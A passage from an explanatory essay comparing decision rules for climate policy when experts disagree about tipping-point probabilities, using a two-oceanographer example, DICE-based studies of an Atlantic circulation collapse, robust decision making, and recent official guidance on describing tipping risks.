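The rule chooses cutting emissions, which would cost at most 10, over waiting, which could cost 12. Economists call it maxmin expected utility because it maximises the minimum expected welfare.

Smooth ambiguity aversion lies between these two. The government weighs the experts as before, but first applies a function φ that makes high expected costs count more than proportionally:

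φ⁻¹[Σ wᵢ φ(C(a, pᵢ))]

A simple choice for φ is the square function. Waiting is then as bad as a certain cost of √[(1² + 12²)/2], or about 8.5, and cutting is as bad as a certain cost of 7.8, so the government cuts.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available if a given expert is right. The government chooses the policy with the smallest

maxᵢ [C(a, pᵢ) − cost of the best policy for pᵢ]

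Waiting costs 2 more than cutting if the worried oceanographer is right, but cutting costs 3.5 more than waiting if the sceptical one is right, so the government waits.

| Rule | Score for waiting | Score for cutting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged beliefs | 6.5 | 7.25 | Wait |
| Worst belief | 12 | 10 | Cut |
| Squared expected costs | 8.5 | 7.8 | Cut |
| Largest regret | 2 | 3.5 | Wait |

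If both oceanographers had said 0.325, the government would have waited under all four rules. So their disagreement, not their average level of concern, leads it to cut under the worst-belief and squared-cost rules.

Squaring is an arbitrary choice. If the government raises costs to a different power, it waits when the power is below about 1.4 and cuts when it is higher. A power of 1 gives the plain average, and as the power grows without limit, the result approaches the worst-belief rule. A government that uses the smooth rule must therefore decide how strongly it dislikes disagreement, and climate scientists cannot determine that for it.

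Minimax regret has a different weakness, because an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the government could also make drastic cuts that cost 8 and remove the risk entirely. If the worried oceanographer is right, the best policy now costs 8, so the largest regret from waiting rises from 2 to 4. The largest regret from strong cuts is still 3.5, and from drastic cuts it is 7. The government therefore switches from waiting to strong cuts, although neither option has changed.

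### What averaging has meant in practice

Climate economists have long averaged expert estimates. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (Kopp, Shwom and colleagues, 2016) describes how Nordhaus obtained the catastrophe allowance in his DICE model. In 1994 he asked a group of economists and scientists for the probability that 3 °C of warming by 2090 would cut world income by 25 percent. The natural scientists' answers averaged 12 percent, and those of the economists who didn't specialise in the environment averaged 0.4 percent. These probabilities imply expected losses of 3 percent and 0.1 percent of income. An average of all the answers from the two groups depends mostly on how many of each Nordhaus invited.

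In 2000 Nordhaus and a co-author doubled the experts' average probability without explaining why and applied it to 2.5 °C of warming instead of 3 °C. They also assumed that risk-averse people would pay two to three times the expected loss to avoid the risk. The resulting allowance for this risk made up about two thirds of the climate damage in that version of DICE. Kopp and colleagues point out that Nordhaus never asked his experts how warming would cause such a loss.

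Averaging can produce a policy much closer to one expert's preference than to another's. Van der Ploeg (2017) imagines a planner with two climate models. In the mainstream model, the best policy limits peak warming to 3.4 °C, and doing nothing leads to 7 °C. In the sceptics' model, warming peaks at 1.3 °C regardless of emissions. A planner who gives the sceptics a 10 percent chance of being right adopts almost the same policy as one who gives them none, because cutting emissions unnecessarily costs far less than doing nothing if the sceptics are wrong. In the two-oceanographer example, the costs of the two possible mistakes are closer, so averaging leads the government to wait.

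### The Atlantic interviews in an economic model

In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni applied the smooth rule to the expert probabilities that Zickfeld and colleagues collected on a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. They fitted a curve to each expert's answers, giving the probability of collapse as a function of warming by 2100, and weighted the experts equally. They then added the possible collapse to DICE. In 2100 the planner learns whether the collapse has happened. If it has, the world permanently loses a further 20 percent of output.

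Their planner has both risk aversion, here written ρ, and model uncertainty aversion, μ, which is a dislike of not knowing which expert's probabilities are right. If μ equals ρ, the planner averages the experts' beliefs. The table gives some of the results, with costs per ton of CO2.

| Planner | Extra reduction in emissions, 2010–2100 | Social cost of carbon, 2015 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
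| No collapse in the model | 0 | $17.70 | 3.1 °C |
| ρ = 0, μ = 0 | 13.4% | $20.40 | 2.91 °C |
| ρ = 1, μ = 1 | 15.3% | $20.80 | 2.89 °C |
| ρ = 1, μ = 10 | 18.8% | $21.50 | 2.84 °C |
| ρ = 10, μ = 1 | 32.2% | $24.40 | 2.65 °C |
| ρ = 10, μ = 10 | 42.4% | $27.00 | 2.50 °C |

Berger and colleagues conclude that model uncertainty raises emission cuts significantly. But its effect on the price of carbon is modest. With ρ at 1, raising μ from 1 to 10 adds 70 cents a ton, while including the collapse at all adds about $3. Other choices matter much more, such as the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare. In a run with ρ at 4 and μ at 10, lowering that rate from 1.5 to 0.1 percent a year raised the social cost of carbon from $23.20 to $83.

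The study also explains why an aversion to disagreement favours emission cuts here. Berger and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance of the experts' probabilities:

σ²(a) = variance over experts of p(a)

where a is the amount of abatement. The Atlantic experts' answers are close together at low warming and far apart at high warming, so cutting emissions moves the world to temperatures at which they nearly agree. In the two-policy example, strong cuts halve both oceanographers' probabilities, to 0.025 and 0.30, which reduces the variance to a quarter. Berger and colleagues prove that if disagreement shrinks as abatement increases, a planner who dislikes it will abate more, provided that this dislike doesn't strengthen as the outlook improves. If disagreement grows with abatement, the effect can reverse. The smooth rule would therefore count against a policy whose effects experts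 dispute, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet.

The DICE analysis reproduces the interview answers accurately and adjusts for the interviews measuring warming from 2000 while DICE measures it from 1900. But the experts' probabilities include collapses that become inevitable by 2100 and finish much later. The model counts the whole loss from 2100 on, which moves much of the damage earlier.

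The 20 percent loss is the average size of past economic disasters, defined as losses of at least 10 percent of output, so it didn't come from the interviews either. Berger and colleagues call it rather speculative. The results depend heavily on this figure. With ρ at 4, raising μ from 0 to 10 reduces cumulative emissions by 1.3 percent if the loss is 10 percent of output, by about 8 percent if it is 20 percent, and by nearly 20 percent if it is 30 percent.

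They justify equal weights partly by citing the interviewers' remark that scientific truth is not a matter of voting. That remark seems to count against equal weights, because equal weighting is very close to voting. In a panel of 11, the three experts who answered zero together get 3/11 of the weight in the planner's belief.

Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal had applied a smooth rule to DICE in 2013, using experts' disagreement about climate sensitivity instead of about what warming would do to the ocean, as in Berger's study. They also found that abatement becomes more valuable as aversion to ambiguity increases, in some plausible cases by a large amount. This agreement suggests that the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the details of the Atlantic interviews, though both studies rely on DICE.

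### Protecting the worst 1 percent

A government may have one probability distribution but little confidence in it. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, studied this case with a version of DICE in which the Atlantic circulation shuts down permanently once greenhouse gases pass a critical level. They varied climate sensitivity, the growth of emissions per dollar of output, the damage from a shutdown, and whether the circulation responds to warming at all, with a 50% chance that it does. They combined eleven values for each of the first three with two for the last, which produced 2,662 equally likely futures.

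They compared the ordinary average with a rule that they call "limited degree of confidence". The planner maximises

β × (average welfare) + (1 − β) × (average welfare in the worst 1 percent of futures)

where β, between 0 and 1, is the planner's confidence in the distribution. With full confidence, the planner cuts about 15 percent of emissions in 2015 and 40 percent in 2100, and the possible shutdown hardly affects the plan. With no confidence, the cuts rise from more than 20 percent to about 80 percent. In the two-policy example, a government could combine the average belief with the worst one in the same way. It would wait if β was above about 0.73 and cut if it was lower.

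McInerney and colleagues also tried a rule called "safety first", which maximises average welfare as long as the worst 1 percent of futures stay above a minimum. The two rules produced practically the same policies. Over most of the range from the policy that simply maximises average welfare to these policies, the planner could greatly improve the worst futures with little loss of average welfare. Near the end of that range, a small further improvement required a large loss. They suggest that a planner might prefer to stop just before that point, and finding it requires computing the whole trade-off curve.

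However, the strict policies are mainly insurance against very high climate sensitivity, which was present in most of the model's worst futures, rather than against tipping. The average loss from a shutdown was only 1.5 percent of output, against 20 percent in the study by Berger and colleagues. A planner with no confidence in the distribution kept cutting emissions sharply even after learning that the Atlantic circulation was safe, because high sensitivity would cause great damage anyway. The results are a good argument for caution about warming in general, but they give little guidance on how an expert's probability of a collapse should affect policy.

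### Is it irrational to dislike disagreement?

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if they had a single probability for each event. Bayesians regard these axioms as requirements of rational choice. In their view, a government that follows the worst-belief rule can contradict its own earlier plans and may pay to avoid information.

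For example, suppose both oceanographers put p at 0.3. Waiting costs 6 and cutting emissions costs 7, so the government waits. A free study will soon show whether the current is steady or swings widely, and the two results are equally likely. The oceanographers disagree about what each result would mean. One thinks wide swings are a sign of approaching collapse, so p would be 0.5 after wide swings and 0.1 after a steady flow. The other thinks swings show that the current can still recover, and would reverse the two probabilities.

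Whatever the study finds, one expert will then put p at 0.5. Under the worst-belief rule, the government will then cut, because waiting will cost 10 and cutting 9. But both experts now put p at 0.3, which makes cutting cost 1 more than waiting. Since the government knows in advance that the study will lead it to cut, it would pay up to a trillion dollars to stop the study, even though the study is free. If it averaged the experts' beliefs instead, it would still put p at 0.3 after either result, and the study would do no harm.

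The government can avoid the contradiction by adding to its set the belief that p will be 0.5 whichever result the study gives. Under that belief, p is already 0.5 today, so the government cuts emissions at once and has no reason to fear the study. But neither oceanographer holds that belief, and adding it makes the government more pessimistic than either of them.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that the evidence can't justify the single probability Bayesians require. A government that treats an average such as 0.325 like the known odds of a dice throw claims knowledge it doesn't have. Berger and colleagues agree with the economist Itzhak Gilboa and others that violating Savage's axioms is not irrational when information is this poor. However, *Finding common ground when experts and models disagree* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2022) lists a lack of internal consistency as a drawback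 of ambiguity aversion.

How people behave doesn't settle how governments should choose a policy. Many people avoid bets with unknown odds, and McInerney and colleagues give this as one reason to look beyond expected utility. But people also make arithmetical mistakes, which governments shouldn't copy. The preference isn't universal among specialists either, since only nine of the 29 climate scientists whom Millner and colleagues tested avoided the urn with unknown odds.

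The more important question is how often the contradiction would arise in practice. In a model by McInerney and colleagues, the planner learns in 2075 whether the Atlantic circulation responds to warming. A safety-first planner values this information more than one who maximises the average, because it makes protecting against the worst futures cheaper. Cautious rules therefore don't necessarily lead governments to refuse information. But everyone in that model agrees on what the 2075 finding means, whereas the trouble in the invented example comes from evidence that experts read in opposite ways. Scientists do dispute what early-warning signals in the Atlantic mean. A government that revises its carbon tax every few years as such evidence arrives should take the Bayesian objection seriously, but the objection has much less force for a single decision that can't be revisited.

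### Who chooses the beliefs?

If a government uses the worst-belief rule, the most extreme expert alone decides its policy. In the two-policy example, the government cuts whenever the highest probability on the panel is above 0.4. At 4 °C, three of the 11 Atlantic interviewees gave answers between 0.4 and 0.6, so the government would cut, even if the other eight had all said zero. Adding one worried expert to the panel can therefore change the policy, which means the official who chooses the panel can decide the outcome. A government that acted only when every expert agreed would have the opposite problem, because a single sceptic could stop it.

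The problem is worse when experts give ranges of probabilities. A government that acts on the worst belief would treat an upper probability of 0.9 as an expert's warning, even if the expert merely knew too little to exclude it. Kriegler and colleagues instructed the experts in their survey to avoid narrow ranges, and that instruction would affect a policy chosen this way from the survey's answers.

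McInerney and colleagues met a similar difficulty in their simulations. Climate sensitivity and the damage from a shutdown both have long tails, so the worst simulated future kept getting worse, without apparent limit, as they ran more simulations. A policy chosen to guard against that future would depend on the sample size. They therefore used the average of the worst 1 percent of futures, which stabilizes as the sample grows. The choice of 1 percent was still a judgment, and they took it from common practice in finance.

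Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree*, offer another way to restrain the extremes. They start from the equal-weight average of the experts' beliefs and let the government consider only beliefs within a chosen distance of it, with a longer distance admitting more extreme beliefs. The government then weighs the best and worst cases among the beliefs it considers. They applied the method to a survey of solar energy experts, whose probabilities of success depended on government research spending, much as the probability of tipping depends on emissions. Larger research budgets looked more attractive once they accounted for the ambiguity in the experts' beliefs.

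A simplified version of their idea works well for the two oceanographers. The government asks how far from equal weights it would have to move to change its decision. If it allows the weight on the worried oceanographer to rise above 0.64, the worst-belief rule leads it to cut. A minister may find it easier to say whether two-to-one odds in favour of that oceanographer are reasonable than to defend a particular probability of collapse.

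The set of beliefs also includes beliefs about the cost of the policy. Suppose an economist on the panel thinks the strong cuts would cost 8 instead of 4. The worst expected cost of cutting is then 8 + 10 × 0.6 = 14, and the worst expected cost of waiting is still 12, so the government waits. A worst-case rule leads to emission cuts only if the people who choose the set are more pessimistic about the climate than about the cost of the policy. Advocates on either side can get the result they want by adding the right beliefs to the set, so a government that uses this rule should publish how it chose the set.

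### Policies that are good enough for many beliefs

Robust decision making, which the decision scientist Robert Lempert developed with colleagues at the RAND Corporation, starts with a proposed policy instead of probabilities. In slides on climate decisions, Weaver contrasts it with "predict then act", in which analysts settle on the most likely future and then design the best policy for it. Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert* describes how analysts run a proposed plan through many possible futures, then use statistics to find what distinguishes the futures in which the plan fails. They use these weak points to improve the plan or find a better one.

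In the running example, suppose the government could also make moderate cuts, which cost 1.5 and remove a quarter of the risk. They have half the effect of the strong cuts for less than half the cost, as one might expect if a country makes its cheapest cuts first. Their expected cost is 1.5 + 15p. The government considers a policy good enough if its expected cost is at most 1.5 more than that of the best policy for the true value of p.

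| Policy | Expected cost | Good enough if p is |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20p | At most 0.55 |
| Moderate cuts | 1.5 + 15p | At most 0.80 |
| Strong cuts | 4 + 10p | At least 0.25 |

Only the moderate cuts are good enough for both oceanographers, although they are not the best policy for either. The scientists now just need to agree on whether there is good reason to think p is above 0.8, which is easier than agreeing on p itself.

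Adding moderate cuts as an option also removes much of the difference between the rules. The government chooses them if it averages beliefs, squares expected costs or minimises regret. It makes strong cuts only under the worst-belief rule, and even then the difference is small, 10 against 10.5. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of a lake that can suddenly fill with algae if pollution passes an unknown threshold. They found robust strategies preferable to maximising expected utility when the uncertainty is deep, the damage may be catastrophic, and the decision maker has enough options to find a robust one. The last condition is not met if the only choices are to wait or to make strong cuts.

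In *Finding Common Ground when Experts Disagree*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2016) propose a way to draw up the list of options without a tolerance such as 1.5. They drop an option only if some other option is better under every expert's beliefs, which they call "belief dominance". A scheme that costs 5 and removes 40 percent of the risk would be dropped, because the strong cuts are cheaper and more effective. Waiting, moderate cuts and strong cuts would all stay. The method gives a government a group of defensible policies, including some that are not the best under any single expert's beliefs. A map that contained only the two oceanographers' beliefs would have missed the moderate cuts.

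Robust decision making has had practical successes. Scientia reports that RAND researchers used it in 2012 to help the US Bureau of Reclamation study the next 50 years of the Colorado River, which supplies water to much of the American West. Lempert gives an example closer to tipping points. The terminals of the Port of Los Angeles stand so high that only an extreme rise in sea level, which could result from a rapid loss of Antarctic ice, would threaten them. Strengthening a terminal during its next scheduled upgrade costs much less than doing so between upgrades, so the port needs to know only whether an extreme rise is likely enough to justify a small extra cost at the next upgrade.

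The method also involves arbitrary choices. If the government tolerated an excess of 1 instead of 1.5, no policy in the table would be good enough for both oceanographers. Analysts also choose which futures to run, and a policy can look robust because they left out a future in which it would fail. In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues compared robust decision making with the info-gap method, which measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a policy fails. They used both methods to assess emission paths for a climate that may have a threshold, and the recommendations were similar but not identical. The similarity is encouraging, but a government would still have to decide what counts as failure.

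A port or a river authority can also strengthen its defences later if the evidence changes. Governments have less room to correct their emissions policy later, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and the climate may cross a tipping point unnoticed. Moderate cuts are therefore a good compromise only if the government can tighten them in time to avoid a tipping point.

### What official guidance recommends

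Many organisations assess risks with an impact-probability matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each risk goes in one cell, whose colour shows how urgent it is. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, a section of the Global Tipping Points Report, call such matrices inappropriate for tipping points because of the uncertainty, the nonlinear changes and the way impacts spread from one system to another. The expert surveys support the point about uncertainty. At more than 4 °C of warming, at least seven specialists put the probability of losing Greenland's ice at 0.5 or more, while another thought the loss probably avoidable, so no single cell can represent both opinions.

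Abrams and colleagues recommend replacing the matrix with a risk register that translates each tipping point into "risk currencies", such as food security, water security and geopolitical stability. This is useful for ministers who don't think in terms of ocean currents. The register still needs probabilities. Abrams and colleagues keep the two sides of the matrix, rating each tipping point's likelihood from very unlikely to certain and its severity from low to catastrophic, and add a rating of their confidence. They also endorse the principle that a best estimate is usually better than none.

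They contrast climate policy with the standards in other industries. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years, and engineers design nuclear plants to withstand hazards with odds of 1 in 10,000. Such a standard is also a decision rule, one that limits the probability of disaster without weighing the cost of doing so.

The oceanographers' probabilities at 4 °C convert to hazard rates of about 0.00026 and 0.0046 a year for each degree of warming since 2000. The planet has warmed by roughly 0.9 °C since then, so the chance that tipping starts this year is about 0.02 percent by the sceptical oceanographer's rate and 0.4 percent by the worried one's. Both chances are below the insurers' limit of 0.5 percent. If the nuclear standard also refers to a single year, its limit is 0.01 percent, and both chances are above it, so the disagreement would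 no longer matter under that standard. It would soon matter a great deal under the insurers' standard, because the worried oceanographer's chance reaches the limit at about 1.1 °C of warming since 2000 and the sceptic's at about 19 °C.

Abrams and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when an action might cause serious harm and the uncertainty is high. Many governments accept the principle, but like the worst-belief rule, it doesn't specify how probable a harm must be before it counts, or how to compare that harm with any harm the precaution might do.

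The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) and the IPCC discussed the language of tipping risk at a workshop in Paris in November 2025. The workshop report, *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), gives the participants' views, not the IPCC's official position. They recommended dropping the IPCC's term "low-likelihood high-impact outcomes" because it gives the impression that the panel has assessed the likelihood and found it low. They proposed "High Impact Potential" events instead, meaning events with severe consequences "whose probability is not well known". Kriegler and colleagues made much the same point in 2009, when they objected to describing tipping points as low-probability events.

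The change removes a misleading word, but it may encourage people to stop asking for the probability. A government deciding whether to strengthen its sea defences against an Atlantic collapse acts as if the probability were above or below some switch point, even if its advisers never give a number.

Participants also recommended storylines, which describe in detail what the world would look like if, for example, the Atlantic circulation collapsed. A storyline has no probability, so a government can't average it with other estimates, but the government can test its plans against it. The Dutch adaptation researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot described such stress tests to the workshop, along with "adaptive pathways" and options that perform well in many futures. In an adaptive pathway, a government takes the steps that make sense now, decides in advance which signals would make it change course, and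 checks that it would have time to respond. A city might raise its sea wall by half a metre and make the foundations strong enough to add another metre later. The approach depends on the signals arriving early enough, and Haasnoot named early warning as an important gap in the research.

One of the workshop's discussion groups doubted that low-regret measures, which help however the climate changes, are enough for poorer countries. Adaptation there often means accepting hardship now for a benefit later. If such a government spends money preparing for a collapse that may never come, it could have less to spend on clinics. The probability of collapse therefore matters more to it than to a rich country that can afford both.

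Participants who discussed how to explain tipping points to the public listed "How likely are they to happen?" among the big unanswered questions. Scientists working on a separate WCRP assessment of tipping points said they were considering a new expert elicitation, partly to avoid overconfidence about thresholds and risks.
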